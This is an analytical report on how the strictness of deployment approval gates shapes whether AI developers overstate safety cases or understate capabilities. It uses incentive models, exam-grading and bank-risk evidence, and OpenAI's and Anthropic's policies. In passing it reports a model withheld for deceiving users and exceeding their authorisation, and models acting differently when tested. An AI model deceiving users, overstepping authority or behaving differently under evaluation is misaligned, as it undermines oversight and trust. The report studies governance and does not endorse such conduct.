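# How the strictness of deployment approval affects the honesty of AI developers' safety cases

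## Safety cases, approval gates and the ways evidence can be distorted

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated way. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and regulators of petrochemical plants and railways later required them for a licence. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Before release, the developer explains in writing why the model will not cause serious harm, and a reviewer judges whether the explanation holds. An approval gate is a decision point at which deployment goes ahead only if a reviewer accepts the evidence.

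The reviewer may be a board inside the company, an outside auditor or a regulator. In each case the developer knows more about the model than the reviewer and stands to gain from approval, so it has the means and the motive to present the evidence favorably.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an imaginary model. The objective is the top-level claim, which defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the developer claims that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That figure is the threshold, meaning the level of demonstrated safety, or of confidence in safety, that the gate requires. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) mentions 0.1% over the whole deployment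 period as a possible limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Both numbers are only illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of 10,000, which suggests how unsettled the choice of threshold is.

Nobody can measure a risk of one in ten million directly. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The developer would need some 30 million years of operation without a failure to establish the sketch's threshold from that record alone. The case therefore has to rest on an argument that connects feasible tests to a claim they could not establish by themselves.

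The argument breaks the top claim into smaller ones that together imply it. Buhl and colleagues use an inability argument, on which the model could not cause the catastrophe even if someone tried to make it do so. Clymer and colleagues spell out what such an argument assumes:

1. A red team (people who play the attacker) has listed the ways in which users or the model itself could bring the catastrophe about.
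2. It has designed proxy tasks, such that a model which fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, extra training aimed at them.
4. Fine-tuning does reliably bring out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay incapable throughout the deployment, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

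Only the third item is a test result. The others are judgements about the tests, and a reviewer who accepts them all has little left to dispute in the conclusion. Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer must instead argue that outside controls such as monitoring would stop the harm, that the model reliably behaves as intended, or, for much more advanced systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

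The sketch lists as evidence an evaluation report with the script that produced it, a report from external red-teamers, the results of consulting experts on where to set red lines, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model after release. The scope states the conditions and assumptions under which the safety case holds. Anyone with a free account can use the hypothetical model online, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer also allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and in scaffolding, the software built around a model to extend its abilities. Once progress reaches that amount, the developer has to write a new case.

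### From author to decision

In the simplest arrangement that Buhl and colleagues describe, a team at the developer writes the case, a separate internal team reviews it, and senior management decides. In nuclear licensing, a regulator both reviews the case and decides. The reviewer checks whether the smaller claims imply the main one, verifies some of the evidence, for instance by rerunning a few evaluations, and takes the rest on trust.

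Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI has proposed a stricter process for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers would read the safety case and each could veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reported in September 2026. However, the guidelines don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, and OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

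In September 2026, OpenAI announced that third parties would assess its safety cases for training, internal deployment and external deployment, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors. Their initial work appears to concentrate on training and internal use, based on a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. Assessment of the release decision, the gate with the most money at stake, will come later, if at all.

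The United States has no federal approval gate for AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to a model for up to 30 days and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would create a gate by giving the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by 30 more. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill and several other congressional proposals had not become law by late November, when the lawyer Tam surveyed them in *United States*.

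The value of approval to a developer is hard to put in money. Approval lets the developer start earning from the model sooner, which matters when rivals release new models every few weeks. The harm from waiting is easier to see. OpenAI tightened its research security in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and the higher standards caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

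The value also varies from model to model. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought that the decision left OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a strong position, which suggests a real sacrifice. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as ordinary business, since the new model would not have served users well. A developer may give up little by withholding a model its customers would dislike, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a dangerous model that customers badly wanted.

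### Three meanings of "strict"

People who call for strict review may want a higher threshold, more intensive checking or heavier consequences for failure, and they often do not say which.

A higher threshold requires the developer to demonstrate more safety, or to do so with more confidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators tolerate less risk for more severe outcomes, as aviation authorities do with a matrix that sets a tolerable likelihood for each severity of harm.

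More intensive checking raises the detection probability, the chance that someone discovers a distorted claim before or after approval, and can do so without changing the threshold. The reviewer might rerun more of the tests or demand access to the model. Clymer and colleagues also propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that evaluators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues are skeptical of risk cases, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

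A developer faces heavier consequences if its safety case fails or is later found to be unsound. It may lose months, pay a fine or have to withdraw the product. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep watching after approval and to revoke the certificate at once if new evidence invalidates the case.

Under California's recommendations of November 2026, the state would set baseline standards, require independent verification throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order a dangerous model shut down, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that the verifiers would give regulators their unredacted findings, and that the recommendations aren't binding until the legislature acts. The shutdown power would depend on evidence of an imminent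 catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans lose control, so it would apply equally to a developer that had lied and to an honest one whose model turned out worse than expected.

A regulator can set the risk threshold and the depth of scrutiny separately. It could require a risk no higher than one in ten million but read only the executive summary of the safety case, or it could set a modest threshold and send inspectors in for months. The two policies may well look equally strict from outside, but they would create quite different incentives for a developer tempted to exaggerate.

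### Forms of distortion

Imagine a developer whose safety case must show that its model gives no serious help to someone making a biological weapon. It could distort the evidence in several ways:

- False statement: it writes that outside biologists tested the final model, when they tested an earlier version.
- Weak testing of dangerous abilities: it gives its testers two days and no fine-tuning, and reports truthfully that they found nothing.
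- Selective reporting, which means submitting genuine results while leaving out unfavourable ones or the number of attempts made: it runs an evaluation ten times with different settings and submits the three runs that stayed under the red line.
- A narrowed scope: the case covers the chat app, while the same model goes on sale to programmers with web access and laboratory software attached.
- A generous reading of an ambiguous result: novices with the model do somewhat better than novices without it, the margins of error overlap, and the developer writes "no uplift".
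- Bias that the author does not notice: the team that built the safeguard also decides which attacks are realistic, and in good faith leaves out the ones that would have beaten it.

Only the false statement is a lie in the ordinary sense. Formal models of approval tend to treat much of this list as a single choice, falsification, which means making a system appear safer than it is, at a cost to the developer. Falsification need not be fraud, since in the example of weak testing every sentence the developer submits could be true.

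The press has also reported something close to a real case of weak testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which relays the Financial Times, reported that in the spring of 2025 OpenAI was giving evaluators days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this reckless. OpenAI answered that it relied on automated tools and on tests of nearly final models. The account is second-hand, the tester is anonymous, and a shorter test may be more efficient. But a reviewer who sees only the result "no dangerous ability found" cannot tell an efficient test from a careless one, and the result is weak evidence if the testers made little effort to find such an ability. For this reason, company safety policies include evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the testing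 organisation METR, describes.

Some of these practices have innocent versions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that its risk assessments cover models released to the public and only in some cases those used internally, and Buhl and colleagues expect that developers of more capable systems may have to argue for the safety of one application at a time. A narrow scope is misleading when the deployment is wider than the safety case covers. Interpreting ambiguous results also requires judgement. Buhl and colleagues concede that inadequate cases will sometimes pass because review is subjective, though fixed rules also have loopholes. They leave open whether subjective review or fixed rules would be easier to game.

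Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, from earlier work with OpenAI, that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The concern here, however, is the developer's conduct.

### Proof of safety and capability thresholds

The gate described so far puts the burden of proof on the developer, since the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the case is convincing. Parts of company policy already work this way. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a survey on an internet forum, quotes a policy that calls for "an affirmative case" that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

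Much company policy relies instead on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. These requirements give developers an incentive not to find dangerous abilities. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored. A more reassuring finding would have avoided this added computation, but OpenAI still reported that Astra might have these abilities.

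A developer that must prove its model is safe but tests it carelessly should be refused approval, because its evidence will be weak. If restrictions apply only when tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, careless testing can instead help the developer, because a dangerous model whose capabilities the tests miss gets the same result as a harmless model that was tested well.

An inability argument makes the capability threshold part of the safety case, so the two overlap in practice. Feakins and colleagues raise this point against all the recent literature on AI safety cases. They observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, whereas the AI cases present a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the end. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who do recommend building the case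 from the start of development, but it seems to describe accurately what inability arguments rest on.

OpenAI has since proposed using the two kinds of gate in sequence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards suffice each time their models were about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI favours measuring capability largely by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts how a text continues. The scores it has published come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Unless outsiders can verify such scores, a developer could avoid proving that its safeguards suffice by reporting that its model had not yet reached the limit.

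A developer whose model falls slightly short of the gate's requirements can do more safety work and apply later, submit an honest case and accept the refusal, distort the case, or give up on the release. Raising the threshold, checking more closely and punishing more severely each change how attractive these options are, possibly in different directions. A stricter gate could therefore bring the reviewer either better evidence or more distorted evidence.

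## How the height of the threshold changes how many developers overstate

Suppose a developer's model has a true safety score of *s*, and the reviewer approves any safety case that reports a score of at least *T*. Approval is worth *V* to the developer. The developer knows *s* and can report a higher score, but each point of overstatement reduces its payoff by *c*. This reduction includes the staff time needed to produce a more reassuring result and the expected loss from getting caught. For now, assume the developer can't make the model safer and the reviewer takes the reported score at face value.

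A developer at or above *T* has no reason to exaggerate. A developer below *T* needs *T* − *s* extra points, which cost it *c*(*T* − *s*). It gains by exaggerating if that cost is less than *V*, or equivalently if *s* is above *T* − *V*/*c*. A developer with a lower *s* gives up, because exaggerating enough to pass would cost more than approval is worth.

The falsification range is the set of true safety levels, just below the threshold, at which a developer gains by overstating. Here it runs from *T* − *V*/*c* up to *T*. If approval is worth *V* = $100 million and each point of overstatement costs *c* = $10 million, the range is 10 points wide. Its lower end is the effective standard, the lowest true safety level that gets approved once developers respond to the formal threshold.

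The straight-line cost is a minor simplification. The cost per point probably rises with the gap, since a developer two points short might only need a generous reading of one ambiguous test, while a developer 30 points short might have to invent results. As long as a bigger gap costs more to cover, and the cost depends only on the size of the gap, the range below the threshold in which developers overstate still has a fixed width.

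### A worked example

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of developers whose true safety is below *x*. The share that overstates is then *F*(*T*) − *F*(*T* − *V*/*c*). The table applies this formula to an invented example in which true safety follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and *V*/*c* is 10 points.

| Threshold *T* | Pass honestly | Overstate and pass | Give up | Overstated share of approvals |
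|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84.1% | 13.6% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 40.6% |
| 55 | 30.9% | 38.3% | 30.9% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 15.9% | 34.1% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| 80 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 97.7% | 94.1% |

As the threshold rises, the share of developers that overstate rises and then falls, because the 10-point range in which developers overstate moves up the scale without changing width. Most developers are near 50, so the range contains the most developers when it is centred there, at *T* = 55. When the threshold goes from 55 to 60, 15.0% of developers switch from passing honestly to overstating, while 19.1% switch from overstating to giving up, so the share that overstate falls by about four percentage points.

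In this model, overstatement declines past its peak only because developers drop out, and almost all of them have done so at *T* = 80. Raising the threshold doesn't make any developer honest. A regulator that saw fewer exaggerated safety cases after tightening its rules could easily conclude, wrongly, that developers had become more honest.

The last column keeps rising because honest passes fall faster than overstated ones. Every developer above *T* − 10 gets approved, but only those above *T* qualify under the formal rule, and in the upper tail of a normal distribution the second group becomes a smaller fraction of the first as *T* rises. This column matters most to a reviewer, since developers that gave up never submitted a safety case. Although very few developers overstate at *T* = 80, the reviewer would be right to assume that any case it receives is overstated.

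The approved models are nevertheless safer at higher thresholds. Their average true safety rises from 50.6 at a threshold of 40 to 73.7 at a threshold of 80, where the least safe model scores 70. Someone who cares only about accidents might therefore accept the exaggeration that comes with a high threshold. But the reviewer also uses safety cases to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, and the cases are a poor record of this when 94% of them are overstated, even if the models are fairly safe.

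### When the hump disappears

The hump depends on developers being bunched somewhere on the scale. If true safety were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the 10-point range below the threshold would contain 10% of developers for any threshold from 10 to 100. The share of approvals based on overstated safety cases would still rise, from 16.7% at *T* = 50 to 50% at *T* = 90, because fewer developers would pass honestly.

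The second series also depends on very safe models being rare enough. If the number of developers above a given score halved with every 10 points, exactly half of all approvals would be overstated at every threshold. With an even longer tail of very safe models, the overstated share would fall as the threshold rose.

The hump can also vanish if approval becomes more valuable as it gets harder to obtain. Strict approval keeps rivals off the market, and customers may pay more for a model that has passed. Suppose that *V*/*c* is 10 points at *T* = 50 and grows by one point for each point the threshold rises. The lower end of the falsification range then stays at 40 however high the threshold goes, so the effective standard doesn't improve. The share that overstates climbs from 34.1% at *T* = 50 to 68.3% at 60 and 81.9% at 70. If *V*/*c* grows only half as fast, the hump survives, but it peaks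 at about 54% near *T* = 62.

It is hard to say which of these cases fits frontier AI. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they use many of the same methods, so their true safety levels may be close together. That would make the hump taller and narrower. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, 68.3% of developers would overstate at *T* = 55 and only 2.3% at *T* = 70. With so few developers, *F* also makes more sense as the reviewer's uncertainty about one model than as a count of companies.

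The regulator can't tell whether a stricter threshold would increase or reduce overstatement unless it knows roughly how safe the models are, which is what it wanted the safety cases to reveal. The range below the threshold in which developers would be tempted to exaggerate is also wider for models in greater demand.

### A developer that commits to its test

In the threshold model, the developer sees how safe its system is and then decides what to report. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) reverses that order, and in its model a stricter standard gives the reviewer better evidence. As *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) restates the set-up, a sender and a receiver start with the same beliefs about the world, the sender chooses an experiment, and the receiver decides what to do after seeing the result.

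At an approval gate, the experiment would be a safety test. Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, and the developer and the reviewer both start out believing it is safe with probability *m*. The reviewer approves if its estimate of that probability reaches *p*. Suppose also that *m* is below *p*, so the reviewer would refuse without further evidence. The developer wants approval as often as possible. It can design any test it likes, but it must choose the design before it knows the result and can't alter the result afterwards.

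1. The developer lets every safe system pass, since failing one would only lose it an approval.
2. It lets an unsafe system pass with some probability *q*. The reviewer knows *q*, and by Bayes' rule its belief after a pass is *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*q*).
3. A higher *q* means more approvals but makes each pass less convincing. The developer therefore raises *q* until a pass brings the reviewer's belief down to exactly *p*.
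4. Solving for *q* gives *m*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *m*)*p*).

With *m* = 0.3, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the chance that an unsafe system passes from 43% to 5%. The share of systems the reviewer approves falls from 60% to 33%, and the share of approved systems that are unsafe falls from half to a tenth. The developer designs a test that is only just convincing enough, so a stricter reviewer gets a more informative test.

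The difference between the two models comes from commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a rule one might later want to break. Suppose the developer in the example could change a failing result to a pass after seeing it, and approval was worth the trouble. It would do so every time, so an unsafe system would always pass. The reviewer would learn nothing from a pass, and its belief would stay at 0.3 whatever standard it had announced. The reviewer must also know how the test works. Otherwise it could not tell a demanding test from a lenient one, and the developer would choose the lenient one.

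Who runs the tests, and when, therefore matters a great deal. A developer would be fairly close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender if it agreed on the full test plan with an outside evaluator before training ended, and the evaluator sent the results straight to the reviewer. A company that tests its model in-house, reads the results and then writes the safety case is closer to the threshold model. The in-house review that Buhl and colleagues describe does not include a commitment like the one with the outside evaluator.

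A developer that commits to a test may still conceal a better one. Gan and Li study a sender that alone knows which experiments are feasible, and that can conceal a feasible experiment but can't invent one. In the simpler case where the receiver also knows which experiments are feasible, they show that the receiver should punish any concealment with the worst outcome it can impose without the sender's help. At an approval gate, that would presumably be refusal. But a reviewer can only punish concealment if it has some idea of which tests the developer could have run, and for new kinds of dangerous ability it often won't.

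### When a demanding audience gets less evidence

*Memory Manipulation* (Leung 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Kamenica and Gentzkow about very high standards. In its model, a politician wants a voter's support and privately holds one piece of verifiable evidence, which may be strong or weak. He can either disclose it or withhold it and tell a story that makes favourable memories easier for the voter to recall and unfavourable ones harder. The voter sees which he has done and corrects for it. If few favourable memories come to mind despite the prompting, she infers that she probably has few.

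Leung's simplest case, which leaves out the politician's evidence, shows why the voter's standard matters. In an illustrative example, the voter starts out undecided and has a single memory, which points the right way 80% of the time. Normally she recalls it half the time. The story raises that chance to 90% if the memory is favourable and cuts it to 10% if it is unfavourable. A voter who recalls a favourable memory is 80% confident in the politician's claim. One who recalls nothing stays at 50% if there was no story but falls to 26% if there was, because recalling nothing now suggests that the memory is unfavourable.

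If the voter needs to be only 40% confident, the story reduces the politician's chance of winning her over from 75% to 45%. If she needs to be 75% confident, it raises his chance from 25% to 45%. Her average belief is 50% with or without the story. The story strongly convinces more voters but also puts more of them off, and a politician facing a demanding voter only cares about the first group.

Leung proves a more general result for voters who require near-certainty. Politicians with strong evidence disclose it, while those with weak evidence withhold it and manipulate. Above a still higher threshold, every politician manipulates, even the one with the best evidence. A single piece of evidence can move a voter's belief only by a limited amount, whereas recalling many favourable memories can make the voter extremely confident. Manipulation makes each of those memories easier to recall, and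 this advantage grows as the threshold rises.

The hump has no falling side in this model because Leung's politician loses nothing directly by manipulating. A developer in the threshold model eventually gives up because overstating would do it too much harm. If developers can sound reassuring with little effort or risk, a very high threshold might therefore lead them to do that instead of discouraging them.

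The analogy with safety cases is loose. Leung's politician must choose between evidence and storytelling, while a developer can put both in the same document. A reviewer who has test reports also relies less on memory than a voter does. The result seems most relevant to an internal board that has approved many earlier AI models and recalls that nothing went wrong, since a safety case that dwells on those releases might influence the board roughly as Leung describes. Leung doesn't test the model on reviewers.

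### Exam scores just below the pass mark

The threshold model predicts that distortion will be concentrated just below the cutoff. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found this pattern in New York's Regents examinations, which pupils must pass to finish high school. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. Until the state changed its rules, teachers graded exams from their own school and had discretion over essays and other open questions. They knew that passing mattered to pupils, and an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

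Dee and colleagues examined 1.6 million exams that pupils in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out those near the cutoffs, and used it to estimate how many pupils would have scored near the cutoffs without inflation. Compared with that estimate, too few scores fell just below each cutoff and too many fell on it or just above. They concluded that teachers had inflated 5.7% of all scores, and 43.9% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The state itself graded similar high-stakes tests for younger pupils, and those scores showed no such pattern.

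These details fit the idea that the harder it is to overstate, the narrower the range in which people do it. On the English exam, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score. A teacher could raise a 61 to the cutoff with one change, but a 60 needed two, and the pattern of missing scores suggests that teachers were much more reluctant to make two. One chemistry exam in 2001 had only multiple-choice questions, which are harder to regrade generously. Teachers still inflated some of its scores, but significantly fewer than on comparable exams.

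The study also supports the explanation for the hump, that total distortion depends on how many cases lie near the threshold. Schools whose pupils had arrived with low test scores inflated 6.9% of all exams, about twice the 3.4% at schools with stronger pupils. Different types of school inflated scores just below the cutoffs at fairly similar rates, but schools with weaker pupils had more scores in that range.

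Other findings fit the basic model less well. The model implies that everyone in the falsification range overstates, but teachers left more than half of the near misses alone, and the share they inflated varied from 24% at a school near the bottom of the ranking to 56% at one near the top. The teachers also didn't seem to be responding to rewards for themselves. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to Regents results, schools in the bonus scheme inflated 41.3% of near misses, compared with 44.2% at the other schools. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. An AI company's interest in approval is more commercial, so the study provides little evidence about how the amount of money at stake would affect the company's behaviour.

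New York raised the score pupils needed in each core subject to graduate from 55 to 65, phasing in the change starting with those who entered high school in autumn 2005. Over the period, score inflation faded around 55 and grew around 65, as the model predicts. But a score of 65 had already earned a more prestigious diploma before the change, and Dee and colleagues did not estimate whether the higher requirement made teachers inflate more or fewer scores in total.

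The measurable drop in score inflation came from changes to the grading rules, while the pass mark stayed at 65. In June 2010, teachers inflated between 62% and 73% of the scores just below it. In 2011, after newspapers had exposed the practice, the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that narrowly failed, and the rate fell to between 13% and 17%. The following year, some schools sent their exams to central sites where teachers from other schools graded them. Inflation at those schools fell to 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but stayed at about 12% in schools that still graded their own exams.

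### Banks that are short of capital

Banks have a more obvious financial motive, and regulators judge them on risk reports they write themselves. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Each bank used its own model to estimate its value-at-risk, a trading loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Regulators multiplied this estimate to set the capital the bank had to hold against trading losses. A bank that reported less risk therefore needed less capital, at least until its losses showed that it had under-reported.

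The design doesn't require knowing a bank's true risk. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed the reported figure only once in a hundred days, or about 0.63 times a quarter. If they exceed it more often, the report was too low. Begley and colleagues counted these breaches in 497 quarterly observations and compared each bank with itself at other times, after removing shocks that hit all the banks in the same quarter.

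The average was 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what honest reporting would produce. But when a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. On some simplifying assumptions, Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank underreported its risk by about 20%. The reported figures of banks with less capital also responded less to recent market volatility. This suggests that these banks were using their discretion over the model's assumptions, perhaps without writing anything an inspector could call false.

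A bank may also run short of capital just when its risk model fails for innocent reasons, as many models did in the financial crisis. To separate innocent failures from deliberate understatement of risk, Begley and colleagues used the rule that a bank with five or more breaches in a year moves from a "green" to a "yellow" zone and faces closer scrutiny and a rising capital charge. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid further breaches, but that reason weakens once it expects to be in the yellow zone. Banks on the green side had 0.28 breaches in the next quarter and those on the yellow side had 2.38.

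That is a large gap, but there were only 24 observations on the yellow side, and a bank with many recent breaches may have a worse model. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality is unlikely to jump at that point. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) provides some independent support from loan syndicates, in which several banks lend jointly. Within the same syndicate, banks with less capital reported lower risk estimates, which is difficult to attribute to the borrower because all the banks were lending to the same one.

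The bank studies compare institutions that were more or less short of capital and do not vary the height of the requirement. A higher requirement could leave more banks short and so lead to more under-reporting, but banks could also respond by raising capital or trading less, and Begley and colleagues did not measure how many would. The falling side of the hump depends on developers giving up. Neither the exams nor the bank reports test this, because pupils sat the Regents exams even if they had little chance of passing, and the banks stayed in business when their capital ran low.

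## Capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies

An AI company whose safety policy contains a capability threshold can gain by understating its model's abilities, much as a bank short of capital gains by understating its risk. A model that crosses the threshold requires expensive safeguards or a delay. Understating abilities also takes less effort than exaggerating a safety case, because test results near a threshold are often ambiguous and the company only has to interpret them in its own favour.

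How much doubt the company settles that way depends on what crossing the threshold would cost. Suppose it believes with probability *p* that its model has crossed. Declaring a crossing costs *D*. If the model has crossed and the company says nothing, someone proves the crossing with probability *q*, and the company then loses *L*. A company that cares only about money declares a crossing if *D* is less than its expected loss from saying nothing, *pqL*, that is, if *p* is greater than *D*/(*qL*).

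With invented figures of *L* = $2 billion and *q* = 50%, a company that would pay $100 million to declare does so once it thinks a crossing is more than 10% likely. If declaring costs $800 million, it waits until it is more than 80% sure, and above $1 billion it never declares. The same ambiguous results could therefore lead to a precautionary declaration where safeguards are cheap and a finding of "not crossed" where they are expensive. Developers who overstate their safety eventually give up if the threshold is high enough, but there is no similar limit here, because staying silent doesn't get harder as the cost of declaring rises.

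A company can change its own safety policy. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the person who led the rewrite has described the pressures that came before it.

### Anthropic's thresholds before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

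Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. At first it was supposed to use tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, instead required the company to argue that each model was still far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests might have missed new dangers or been too conservative, and the company's most accurate tests changed often. The new rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but it also gave it more freedom to choose its tests after seeing how a model performed.

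That month, Anthropic also admitted in the policy's update notes that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. The lapse seems minor, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly address chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the company did so because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nine months after the activation, he wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic thus accepted the safeguards while unsure how high the risk was,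 as one would expect if they were not too burdensome. Anthropic (2026) later described their burden on its operations as reasonable.

The same month, version 2.2 made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet. Among insiders, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state from the threats it covered, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, rather than the few employees capable of stealing a model. That argument is plausible, but Anthropic had set the standard, narrowed it in the month it had to meet it, and judged whether it had succeeded.

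The ASL-3 requirement produced real safety work. Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. The policy made this work a declared goal for departments that had other priorities. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he considers it proof that such a policy can make a company do safety work it would otherwise neglect.

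### Pressure to find that a model had not crossed

The next thresholds were much more demanding. Anthropic had left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to include protecting the company's models from theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

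Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have done the company great damage, and Karnofsky didn't think the public would have gained much from it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

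Karnofsky also noticed that people worked with less urgency than they had on ASL-3. They could try projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. In the threshold model, developers far below the threshold stop trying to get approval. The distant requirement seems to have stopped motivating Anthropic's staff, though they didn't give up on safety.

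Karnofsky took part in the process he describes, and his admission reflects badly on his employer. However, he had been pushing to relax the policy since February 2025, partly because of the pressure, and he doesn't cite any finding that was wrong because of it. Anthropic's official announcement of version 3.0 gives more weight to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone.

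One decision from that month at least shows how much room for judgement there was. A model would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the company would then have to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold. Anthropic did at least some of the work that a crossing would have required, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though a cynic could still say that it narrowly avoided the requirement.

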